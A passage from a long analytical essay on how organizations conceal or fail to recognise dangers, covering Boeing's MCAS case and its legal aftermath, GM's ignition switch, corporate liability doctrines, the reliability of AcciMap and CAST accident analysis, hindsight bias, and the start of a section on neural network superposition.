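The tenth reading was no more informative than the others. It had such a large effect because many members were already close to the threshold, though none of them could have known this about the rest. The researchers can see how close each member was because their program stores every member's probability. In an organization, an investigator would probably find a burst of messages announcing agreement and, just before it, one trivial piece of news.

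### What makes a group's reasoning traceable

The navigation team and the simulated network both spread their reasoning over many members. An observer on the ship passes on a bearing, a partial result that the plotter can check against two others, but a member of the network passes on only a verdict, without the evidence or the degree of doubt behind it. Similarly, NASA's headquarters received a single chart in place of Thiokol's 18 pages.

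It also matters whether each result has a fixed place in the procedure. Everyone on the bridge knows that a bearing will become a line on the chart, but in a garbage-can process, even a complete transcript might not show which problem a decision was supposed to solve. Independent contributions help too, because three bearings taken separately can expose a mistake that three colleagues may all repeat if they have already persuaded each other.

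A recall committee cannot copy all of this. Navigators use a method developed over centuries, and they can check for mistakes every three minutes. Managers have no equivalent of the third line on a chart to show them that they have misjudged a safety risk. But each manager could write down an answer to each question before the discussion, and the minutes could state the rule for combining the answers. The record would then include Baker's and Cole's reasons and show that neither had won a majority. The managers might become more guarded, as the members of the Federal Open Market Committee seem to have done when they learned about their transcripts. They would at least find out during the meeting that their answers contradicted each other.

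## Did nobody intend the harm, or was intent hidden?

The three managers who voted against a recall had each answered honestly, but an investigator can't assume this of a real company. Managers who knowingly left a dangerous car on the road would also claim that nobody in particular had decided to. If they had been careful, they would have discussed the danger by telephone and let a committee record its agreement to something vague, so the files would support their claim. The better they hid their decision, the harder it would be to distinguish their company from one where nobody had made it.

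Explanations based on an organization's structure can also excuse people who knew. Every deliberate wrong in an organization happens under some budget, schedule and chain of command, so a structural explanation is always available. If structure excuses Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz for keeping the argument over the seals from the head of the shuttle program, it would probably excuse almost anyone who withheld a warning.

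### Calculation or organized mistake

Diane Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that her first impression of the Challenger commission's report was that it described "amoral, calculating managers". An amoral calculator breaks a rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Vaughan eventually came to believe that mistakes like the launch are "socially organized and systematically produced".

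These views predict different behaviour in private. People who know about a danger and hide it should sound more worried in private messages than in public statements, and should tell different audiences different things. People making an organized mistake believe what they tell outsiders. They may even trust the product themselves, like the General Motors quality manager who thought of it as an inconvenience when his own Cobalt stalled. A motive to save money is weak evidence either way, because both views allow for cost pressure.

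People can also hide one thing while being honestly wrong about another. An engineer might deliberately keep quiet about a change only to avoid paperwork, believing that the change is harmless. Before asking whether someone intended the harm, an investigator has to separate what people hid from what they thought would happen.

### Two names for one system

Boeing is a good test because many of its employees' private messages became public. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pitched too high. In two crashes that killed a total of 346 people, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

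Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX after a short computer-based course. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have required flight simulator training instead, which might have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* (Koenig, 2022).

The best evidence of concealment is an e-mail of 7 June 2013, which appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In it, a Boeing employee summarized a meeting about how to describe MCAS and wrote that if they emphasized that it was a new function, there might be "greater certification and training impact". The group planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system that older 737s already had, and to keep calling it MCAS inside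 the company. They also planned to make a presentation to European regulators match this description. They consulted a Boeing employee who did approval work on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. This person was supposed to protect the FAA's interests, and agreed to the plan.

A group at Boeing wrote down both its motive and its plan to describe MCAS differently to different audiences, so nobody has to infer why Boeing described it as it did. The accounts of NASA and General Motors include no comparable document.

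However, the passages that the committee quotes are about cost and training, and do not mention danger. MCAS was also technically part of the Speed Trim system, as the committee acknowledged. One of Boeing's lawyers told the committee that employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the system's existence and objected to how Boeing had presented it. (Democratic staff wrote the report, but the e-mail does not depend on their interpretation.)

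Some people at Boeing knew about the danger. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA. In 2015 and 2016 engineers raised concerns about the system's reliance on a single sensor and about whether a pilot could counteract repeated activations. They did not tell the FAA either, and no rule specifically required them to. But if there was a conspiracy to hide the danger, it did not include the chief engineer of the MAX program, who approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

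The timing of Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual looks worse. On 30 March 2016 senior managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful and let it work at low speeds. Boeing asked the FAA for permission within hours, and the FAA agreed. Boeing may have wanted to keep pilots and regulators from learning about the more powerful version, or the people who dealt with the manual may not have heard about the redesign.

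Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for Boeing's conduct after the first crash, in October 2018. Boeing sent airlines a safety bulletin on 6 November that did not mention MCAS, and did not send them a description of the system until four days later. In January 2019 it still defended its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manuals. But the FAA's emergency order of 7 November did not mention MCAS either, and Boeing made its January argument openly, in a letter to the FAA. The letter suggests that people at Boeing still believed their earlier judgment at least as much as it suggests that they were hiding something.

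### The chief technical pilot

Prosecutors charged only one person over the crashes. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the MAX, advised the FAA on what pilots' training and manuals should include. Despite his title, he flew only simulators and was not an engineer. A grand jury indicted him in October 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, he discovered an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and deliberately kept it from the FAA. As a result, the FAA removed all mention of MCAS from the document that determined pilots' training.

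The case relied heavily on Forkner's messages to his deputy. After MCAS seemed to activate at low speed in a simulator, he wrote, "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, a Boeing test pilot testified at Forkner's trial in March 2022 that the simulator had malfunctioned and that MCAS could not have activated in the simulated conditions. Forkner had reported the malfunction at the time.

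Taken literally, the message describes a falsehood that Forkner told unknowingly, so the prosecution had to show that he then learned the truth and stayed silent. David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, testified that Forkner phoned him after the simulator session and that he confirmed that MCAS now worked at low speeds. No record showed that the call had happened, and no e-mail, text or memo mentioned it. In the Victorian hotel case, by contrast, a log proved that a call had taken place but not what the two men meant.

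The defence countered Loffing's memory with a description of MCAS that Boeing's engineers had sent to Forkner's group. The engineers never updated it to include the low-speed function, and they kept sending it. The jury acquitted Forkner of four counts of wire fraud after less than two hours of deliberation.

Forkner's acquittal means the jurors had a reasonable doubt, but they may still have thought he probably knew. Stacey Klein, his counterpart at the FAA, had testified that "he lied". But the outdated document is good evidence that knowledge at Boeing was scattered, regardless of what Forkner learned by telephone. As with General Motors' unchanged part number, readers could not tell from it that anything had changed. A lawyer who had once defended the FAA told Law360 that the agency and any manufacturer seeking approval have so many contacts that a chief technical pilot could not have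 been the agency's only source.

### The case against Boeing

By then Boeing had already admitted fraud, accepting in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The agreement does not name them, but one was clearly Forkner. Boeing promised not to contradict these facts in public. Its employees could still dispute them if prosecutors charged them, so Forkner could contest in court what Boeing had admitted.

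The agreement also shows how the FAA could be both informed and deceived. One part of the FAA decided whether the aircraft was safe to fly, and another decided how much training pilots needed. The two had different staff and reporting lines, and dealt with separate teams at Boeing. Prosecutors found that the technical pilots misled the training side about the expanded MCAS, while other Boeing employees had told the safety side about it. This fits a few people trying to hide MCAS only from the officials who could require simulator training better than it fits a company trying to hide it from the whole FAA.

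The fine was $243.6 million, equal to what Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training. An amoral calculator who expected only that fine would expect to profit from cheating unless detection was certain. Boeing also had to provide $500 million for the victims' families and $1.77 billion for airlines, which brought the total to about $2.51 billion. Against that total, cheating pays if the chance of getting caught is below about 10 per cent (243.6 / 2,513.6 = 0.097). But the total leaves out most of the cost of the crashes, including a 20-month grounding. Cheating therefore makes sense for someone who wanted to save on training and thought a crash very unlikely, but little sense for someone who understood the danger.

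Prosecutors wrote that the misconduct was not "facilitated by senior management". That may be true, but the agreement is also an official rationale that Boeing and the government negotiated when both wanted to settle. Boeing could blame two employees and protect its executives, and the government could avoid a trial.

The settlement did not last. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* gives the main dates. Boeing pleaded not guilty in January 2023, two years after admitting the facts. In May 2024 prosecutors found that it had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing then negotiated a plea deal, which Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that December. In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance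 consultant.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 but warned that the deal would not ensure the safety of the flying public, according to ArcaMax. The government had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it further punishment, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Some of the victims' families appealed. On 31 March 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that the court had no power to review whether the dismissal served the public. It declined to consider the complaint about the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), published by The Volokh Conspiracy, the families' lawyer objected that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023. The court refused in May to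 rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaches the 2025 agreement.

No jury has therefore heard the criminal case against Boeing. A civil jury heard a fraud claim by LOT Polish Airlines, which sought $250 million for losses from the grounding. On 22 May 2026 the jury found that LOT had not proved by "clear, cogent, and convincing evidence" that Boeing had misrepresented or concealed information about the MAX, according to ch-aviation. The verdict concerned what Boeing told one customer, so it does not contradict the company's admission about the FAA. But Boeing received something in return for that admission, which is a reason for caution in treating it as proof of intent.

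### What General Motors admitted

General Motors made a similar deal in September 2015. Federal prosecutors charged the company, but no individuals, with wire fraud and with concealing the switch defect from its regulator. They deferred the case in return for the $900 million forfeiture. The company admitted that by the spring of 2012 some of its staff knew the switch could stop airbags from deploying, but it did not tell the regulator until February 2014.

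The admission is hard to reconcile with Anton Valukas's testimony that he found nobody who had deliberately withheld what they considered safety information. An engineer might see a stalled engine as an inconvenience rather than a safety problem, but could hardly see a disabled airbag that way. However, the admission covers only the last two years, so it does not show that the committees of 2005 knew the cars they were leaving on the road were dangerous.

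### Convicting a company when no employee is guilty

American law usually holds a company liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Boeing accepted responsibility on this basis. The rule is of little use if no single employee knew enough to be guilty.

In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew, an approach called the collective knowledge doctrine. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than that by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had filed no reports. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court agreed, reasoning that companies divide up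 knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

Under the doctrine, the hypothetical hospital with the four memos would have known it was about to double a patient's dose. That is an odd use of "known", because nobody there could have acted on the knowledge without first putting it together. The doctrine also cannot establish intent, because four innocent states of mind do not add up to a guilty one. In the bank's case, the court had separate evidence of flagrant indifference to the reporting rules. Later courts have been wary of extending the doctrine. In United States v. Science Applications International Corp. (2010), a civil fraud case, another appeals court refused to let jurors find that a contractor had guilty knowledge by combining what innocent employees knew.

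English law traditionally took the opposite approach. Under the identification rule, a company had a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" had one. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no light on the bridge to show that they were open. Captains had asked for such lights, but managers on shore had dismissed the idea. A public inquiry found fault at every level of the company. But the manslaughter prosecution failed in 1990 because the evidence did not show that any one directing mind was guilty.

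The rule favoured large companies, whose directors are furthest from the work. In 2007 Parliament replaced it for manslaughter with an offence based on gross failures in how a company manages or organizes its activities. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the failure. Prosecutors no longer need to find a single guilty director, and they do not have to prove that the company intended anything.

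Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995 lets courts attribute intention to the company itself. Prosecutors can try to prove that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law. They have rarely relied on these provisions, perhaps because culture is hard to prove. The legal scholar Elise Bant suggests looking at the systems of conduct, policies and practices that a company adopts and operates, which are more concrete. Her theory of "systems intentionality" holds that a company manifests its intentions through these systems.

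Bant's approach suits the 2013 plan at Boeing. The plan set out what staff should call MCAS inside and outside the company, and a certifier approved it. Its purpose was to limit extra certification work and training, which a court could infer without deciding what Forkner heard on the telephone. The approach is harder to apply to General Motors' committees, which caused delay year after year although nobody had designed them to. If every regular result of a system counted as intended, there could be no organized mistakes. The delay looks more intentional if managers learned that the committees were causing it and left them unchanged.

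### Who builds an accountability sink?

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies uses "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which nobody who can be reached can answer for a decision. For example, a passenger whose flight has been cancelled complains to an employee at the desk. The employee is following a policy they cannot change, and the passenger cannot reach whoever wrote it. The complaint stops at the desk, so the airline does not learn from it.

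Someone may have built the accountability sink on purpose. A manager who expects complaints could remove the staff's discretion so that nobody has to deal with those complaints. The manager made that decision, even if no individual decided on any of the later refusals. A sink can also form out of reasonable steps, such as when one manager writes a policy so that staff treat passengers equally, another closes a complaints office to save money, and a third hires a contractor to run the desk.

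An investigator can ask who proposed the arrangement and whether anyone had warned what it would do. It helps to describe the outcome narrowly, as Dennis Thompson advises, because "who closed the complaints office?" has an answer even if "who cancelled the passenger's right to an answer?" does not. What happened after the first complaints matters even more. A manager who learns that customers cannot reach anyone with authority and leaves the arrangement in place has chosen it, even if someone else built it.

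Employees took no notes at some of General Motors' safety meetings. Someone intended this if a lawyer told them not to take any, but perhaps nobody did if they copied one another out of a vague fear of lawsuits. Boeing did not create the FAA's division between safety and training, but people at Boeing could still take advantage of it.

### How concealment and mistake combine

In 2013, people at Boeing agreed to describe MCAS in a way that deliberately played down its novelty. They wrote down both the plan and the reason, so this was not an emergent result of the company's structure. There is no similar evidence that they meant to put a dangerous aircraft into service, or that they foresaw what MCAS would become three years later. Knowledge of the danger was scattered, since the test pilot's slow response in the simulator, the reliance on one sensor and the risk of repeated activations were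 known to some people at Boeing but not to the chief engineer who approved the system.

International regulators who reviewed the case found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups at the FAA in fragments, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported. They believed that the FAA's technical staff, if fully informed, would probably have demanded a closer study, which would probably have revealed that the system could overpower the pilots' controls. Playing down MCAS made that study less likely, so people who were hiding only its novelty also helped to keep others, and themselves, from learning of the danger.

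At General Motors, the mistake came before any concealment. Most of the engineers who called stalling an inconvenience seem to have had nothing to hide, though Ray DeGiorgio's failure to change the part number and his later denials may have been concealment. By 2012, some employees understood what the switch could do, and reporting the defect meant admitting that the company had misjudged it for years. They had a reason to stay silent that the 2005 committees did not have.

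## Can accident analysis find causes that nobody recorded?

Courts look for someone who knew about a danger. Accident researchers also want to explain why others did not know, and they have developed methods for working this out from scattered evidence. In two of the best known, AcciMap and CAST, an analyst diagrams an organization and its surroundings instead of listing culprits, hoping to find causes that no document mentions.

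### What a chain of events leaves out

Investigators have traditionally worked backwards from an accident through a chain of events. For a crash in a Chevrolet Cobalt, the chain might be that Ray DeGiorgio approved a weak switch, the key slipped on a rough road, the engine and airbags shut off, and the car hit a tree. An investigator who stops at DeGiorgio will call his approval the root cause.

This explains the crash fairly well, but not the ten years that General Motors took to recall the car. For most of that time the problem was that committees did not change the switch, and inaction is hard to fit into a chain of events. The choice of root cause is also somewhat arbitrary, because an investigator could just as well go back one more step, to the rules that let one engineer approve such a part without a check.

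The Danish engineer and safety researcher Jens Rasmussen had a more basic objection. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that if a safety measure had removed the root cause of an accident, something else would probably have set the accident off later. He also thought that investigators can too easily find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone normally did. Nobody who writes a rule can foresee every situation, so workers practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by following them exactly.

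Rasmussen found it difficult to identify separate decisions when he studied people at work. Experienced staff mostly choose among familiar options without analysing the situation. If that is common, an investigator who asks who made a decision may be asking about an event that never happened. The officials in Victoria who said that private guards had become an "assumption" may have been describing an ordinary way of working.

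### Work that drifts towards an accident

Rasmussen pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third leads to an accident. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, more or less at random. But managers encourage the cheaper variations and workers prefer the easier ones, so over time the work moves away from bankruptcy and overwork and towards an accident. Safety campaigns push in the opposite direction, but only while someone keeps them up.

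People usually notice when they are losing money or working too hard. A shrinking safety margin is much harder to notice, especially in a system with several layers of protection. If a plant has three safeguards and a technician stops maintaining one of them, nothing happens. The danger depends on what other people have done with the other two, which the technician probably can't see.

The capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge is one of Rasmussen's examples. His diagram of the accident includes weight that a shipyard added, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, the design of the berth, and time pressure from the service's managers. People in different departments and companies were each trying to save money, and none of them could easily see how their choices combined with everyone else's.

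Scott Snook developed a similar idea in *Friendly Fire* (2000), which studies how two American fighter jets came to shoot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He used the term "practical drift" to describe how units gradually replace written procedures with habits that suit their own work. This may cause no trouble until the units have to rely on each other while each assumes that the others still follow the written rules. Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) emphasizes that the steps are small. Each differs only slightly from a previous one that seemed to work, and regulators may drift along with the company. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* traces Dekker's idea back to Rasmussen's boundaries.

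Drift describes NASA quite well, since budget and schedule pressure accompanied the normalization of deviance there. It fits General Motors less well, because the switch was weak and the problem was labeled a convenience issue from the start. An explanation of the General Motors case has to account for a mistaken belief that hardly changed for years.

### AcciMap

Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, set out a way of mapping an accident across a whole society, called AcciMap. It normally has six levels:

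1. Government policy and budgets
2. Regulators and industry associations
3. Local government and company management
4. Technical and operational management
5. Physical processes and the actions of the people involved
6. Equipment and surroundings

An early map by Rasmussen shows how an analyst charts an accident. A truck carrying oil went into a ditch, its tank ruptured, and the oil reached a drinking-water supply. The analyst starts with the critical event, in this case the loss of control over a dangerous cargo. The factors closest to that event go near the bottom of the map. They include the truck's speed, another truck blocking the road, the snow, and a roadside boulder.

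The analyst then asks what made each of these possible and moves up the levels. The haulage firm had drawn up a transport schedule under competitive pressure. Someone had set a budget for maintaining the road. Regulations covered the choice of route and the design of the tank, and national transport policy was at a level above them. The analyst then draws an arrow from each factor to what it helped cause. Many arrows start from the ordinary work of people who had never heard of the truck.

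### STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, also treats accidents as a problem of whole systems, but she relies more on the engineering of control. Her theory is called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), argues that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and assume that accidents happen because some component fails. Software rarely fails in this sense. It does what its developers intended, and sometimes that is dangerous. (Boeing's MCAS is an example.)

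In STAMP, an accident happens when the controls on a system do not keep it within safe limits. A controller can be a person, a committee or a computer. It acts on a process, receives feedback about the results, and chooses its next action using its process model, which is its representation of the process. Even a careful controller can do something disastrous if this model is wrong. Controllers have controllers of their own, and the whole hierarchy, from operators up to regulators and legislators, is called the control structure.

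Leveson illustrates this with a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst pellets, and they warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the pellets and produced gas. When the liquid level in another vessel got too high, an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. Although the safety devices worked as designed, the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

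The operators had increased the heat when it was already too high because they thought the reactor was warming up too slowly. Nobody had trained them to start up the plant, they expected the pressure to fluctuate, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They also believed, like the designers, that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this to be true, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

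CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the procedure for investigating an accident with STAMP. Leveson's handbook divides it into five steps. The analyst:

1. gathers the basic facts and states which hazard the controls should have prevented;
2. draws the control structure;
3. examines each controller in turn, including its unsafe actions, its process model and the feedback it received;
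4. looks for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or changes that nobody reviewed;
5. recommends improvements.

### GM's convenience label in both methods

General Motors' belief that a stall was a matter of convenience makes a good test, because it was wrong, it mattered, and no single person was responsible for it. An AcciMap of the belief might contain the following:

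| Level | Contributing factors |
|---|---|
| Government | (empty) |
| Regulators | The federal regulator never identifies the defect |
| Company management | Years of cost-cutting; in 2004 GM argues to the regulator that stalls are not a safety problem |
| Technical management | Committees class stalls as an inconvenience and want a business case for any repair |
| People's actions | A quality manager stalls in his own Cobalt and thinks little of it; engineers do not know that the airbags switch off |
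| Equipment | A weak switch; a computer that disables the airbags when the key is in Accessory |

Anton Valukas's findings support some of the arrows between these factors, including those from the engineers' ignorance about the airbags to the label and from the label to the rejected repairs.

There is no known testimony that GM's 2004 argument to the regulator influenced the committees' view of the Cobalt a few months later, and that argument was about something else. An arrow from one to the other would be a guess. It might also point the wrong way, since GM may have made the argument because its engineers already thought stalls were harmless. Nothing on the finished map would distinguish this guess from the other arrows.

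Congress may have had influence even though the top row is empty. An analyst who relied on Valukas's inquiry would probably have little to put there, because the inquiry was about GM.

An analyst using CAST would begin with the hazard, a moving car that can lose engine power and its airbags at the same moment. The control structure runs from the regulator through GM's management and committees to the engineers and the car. Feedback travels up through test drives, customer complaints, crash reports and lawsuits. The unsafe action in 2005 was closing the problem without improving the switch. In the committees' process model, a stalled car was a nuisance, but its driver was as well protected as before.

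The analyst then compares what the committees needed to know with the feedback they got. The committees knew the key could slip, since GM told its dealers so. They also needed to know which other systems depended on the key's position, but apparently nobody told them. The state trooper's report and other evidence about the airbags came long after the committees had settled on the label, and went to investigators or into the files. Those investigators also got false feedback from the unchanged part number.

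GM's files would not have shown that nobody warned the committees about the airbags, because people do not document warnings they fail to give. An analyst can still find the gap by working out what the committees would have needed to know. This is the best argument that accident analysis can find unrecorded causes. A list of culprits would miss the gap, and replacements for the employees GM dismissed could have made the same mistake with the next part if nobody had to check what else depended on it.

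CAST is less helpful in explaining why GM's staff did not regard the loss of power steering and power brakes as a safety problem in itself. An analyst can use it to identify this belief and what depended on it, but cannot determine where the belief came from unless a witness or document explains it.

### Tests of the methods

In 2012, Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter compared AcciMap, STAMP and the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) by applying them to the drowning of six students and their teacher in a New Zealand gorge. HFACS requires analysts to sort errors and their background into fixed categories, from unsafe acts up to organizational influences. The three methods gave significantly different results. Salmon and colleagues recommended AcciMap, with standard categories of failure added. But the comparison covered only one accident, and a method can be useful without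 being accurate.

*What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 published applications, of which 43 used HFACS, 20 used AcciMap, six used CAST and four used another method. The methods are supposed to draw attention to governments and regulators, but the analysts mostly found causes near the accident. In the AcciMap studies that used the standard levels, the average map had 13.4 factors at the level of physical processes and people's actions, and only 3.2 at the level of government. For example, the AcciMap of a train derailment at Grayrigg, England, in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) had 31 factors at the level of physical processes and actions and none at the level of government.

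Hulme and colleagues thought this probably reflected the available information more than the real causes of accidents. Most of the AcciMap studies relied on official reports. If the original investigators never questioned a minister about a budget cut, an analyst who reads their report will not learn why the minister made it.

Analysts also have a lot of freedom in drawing an AcciMap. Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues, in *‘Remixing Rasmussen’* (2017), reviewed 26 studies and found that 15 did not describe how the maps had been constructed. This omission matters more because the tests so far suggest that different people don't produce similar maps.

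In 2019 Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson compared four independent analyses of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry that capsized in 2014, killing 304 people. The causes that different analysts identified overlapped by 65 per cent when they used CAST and by 38 per cent when they used AcciMap. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 per cent.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test, reported in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*. They trained safety practitioners and researchers in AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, then had them analyse a 2018 crash in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Thirty people completed the same analyses twice, four weeks apart, and the team compared ten of the more experienced participants with one another.

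The main measure was the hit rate, which is the share of the items in one analysis that also appear in the other. The researchers considered anything above 0.8 acceptable. These are the typical scores (means for the same analyst and medians for different analysts):

| Task | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: placing factors on levels | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| AcciMap: drawing links between factors | 0.36 | 0.27 |
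| CAST: matching factors to controls and feedback | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| CAST: classifying the type of failure | 0.43 | 0.56 |

At a hit rate of 0.36, someone who drew 50 arrows in the second session would have drawn only 18 of them in the first. This inconsistency is a serious problem because the arrows are supposed to be the explanation. Only four of the 30 participants agreed with themselves at a rate of 0.6 or more.

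Hulme and colleagues also calculated a correlation that takes account of the options both analyses rejected, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Between different analysts, the correlation was 0.49 for CAST, 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for AcciMap. When analysts were compared with themselves, the methods scored about the same.

The test was harder than real work in some ways and easier in others. Participants had an hour for each analysis, and most had little experience with the methods. Only two rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high. But the researchers gave them a list of causes, so they did not have to find any themselves. For CAST they also received a finished control structure, which may explain CAST's better score. Hulme and colleagues expected that reliability would have been lower if participants had drawn their own.

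People can agree with each other and all be wrong, so *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared participants' analyses with an expert one. The correlation was only weak to moderate for all three methods, which the researchers considered unsatisfactory. An expert analysis can also be wrong, but a method is hard to rely on if trained practitioners cannot use it to reach the same results as an expert.

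Leveson offers more favourable evidence from a fertilizer plant, although it concerns predicting accidents. Before the plant opened, an experienced team used an established method called HAZOP and recommended 436 actions. They missed a requirement for a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Another expert team, who knew nothing about the fire, then applied STPA, the version of STAMP for predicting hazards. Both methods gave useful results, but the researchers concluded that the HAZOP had left important gaps. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons of this kind have been made. This one is weak evidence about whether CAST gives the right explanation after an accident.

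### Knowing how it ended

Accident analysts know the outcome, which the people they study did not know when they acted. Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, tested how knowing the outcome affects people's judgment. He gave students a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students were not told the outcome. Others read an extra sentence stating what had happened, which in most cases was false.

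Students who did not know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the average estimate was 21.3 per cent among students who did not know the outcome and 38.4 per cent among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all of them, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than those who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

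The outcome students were told also affected which facts they considered relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one group, students told of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those told of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, and they overestimated what they would have known.

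FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of later attempts to repeat the research, lists one success and two failures. The successful attempt, in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large effect. Hindsight probably affects judgment, but it doesn't necessarily add 10.8 points to an investigator's estimate.

Hindsight is a particular problem for AcciMap because a map contains only what contributed to the accident. The trooper's report about the Cobalt's airbags looks like an unmistakable warning today. To judge whether GM's staff should have recognized it in 2007, one would need to know how many other reports they received and how many of those were wrong, but the map would not include the false alarms. The managers who compared O-ring damage with temperature made a similar mistake when they left out the flights without damage.

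### What defenders say

Defenders of CAST can reply that it is designed to reduce hindsight bias. An analyst has to explain why heating the reactor seemed right to the operators, which is more useful than just listing their errors. But analysts reconstruct those beliefs already knowing the outcome, and may choose the ones that fit their explanation of the accident. The safest evidence for a process model is what the controller wrote or did before the accident, such as GM's notice to its dealers.

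Different maps of one accident may not contradict each other, because accidents have many causes and each analyst may have found some of them. Hulme and colleagues also suggest that teams, better training and software might improve agreement. But this does not help much with the people who drew different arrows when they worked from the same list of factors a month later. Until someone shows that the methods have become more reliable, it makes sense to treat each arrow as a claim that needs its own evidence. The analyst can cite the supporting document or testimony next to each arrow and mark the arrows that are guesses.

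Gaps in official reports are perhaps the easiest problem to address, because investigators could use these methods while they can still interview people. The report on the Moerdijk explosion does not explain why the plant's control system was not set up to help operators during a restart, or to stop the process when the pressure rose too fast. Leveson found this gap by analyzing the control structure, but only after the investigation was over. She argues that if the investigators had done the same from the start, they could have asked the designers why.

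## How much of a neural network's spread-out computation can be explained?

Accident analysts can seldom test the causal arrows on their maps. They can't, for example, go back to 2005, tell General Motors' committees about the airbags, and see whether the committees decide differently. Researchers can do a similar test on a neural network by changing a number inside it and running the network again, but they still find it hard to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

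### Why one neuron rarely means one thing

A neuron in an artificial network is a unit that computes a single activation. A network would be much easier to explain if each neuron stood for one concept, such as basketball or Texas. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes early studies that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so no sensible label fits them.

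One likely reason is superposition, according to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, called a feature, and these patterns overlap.

The smallest example has two neurons and three features. Treat the two activations as coordinates in a plane, and let each feature be an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

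| Active feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

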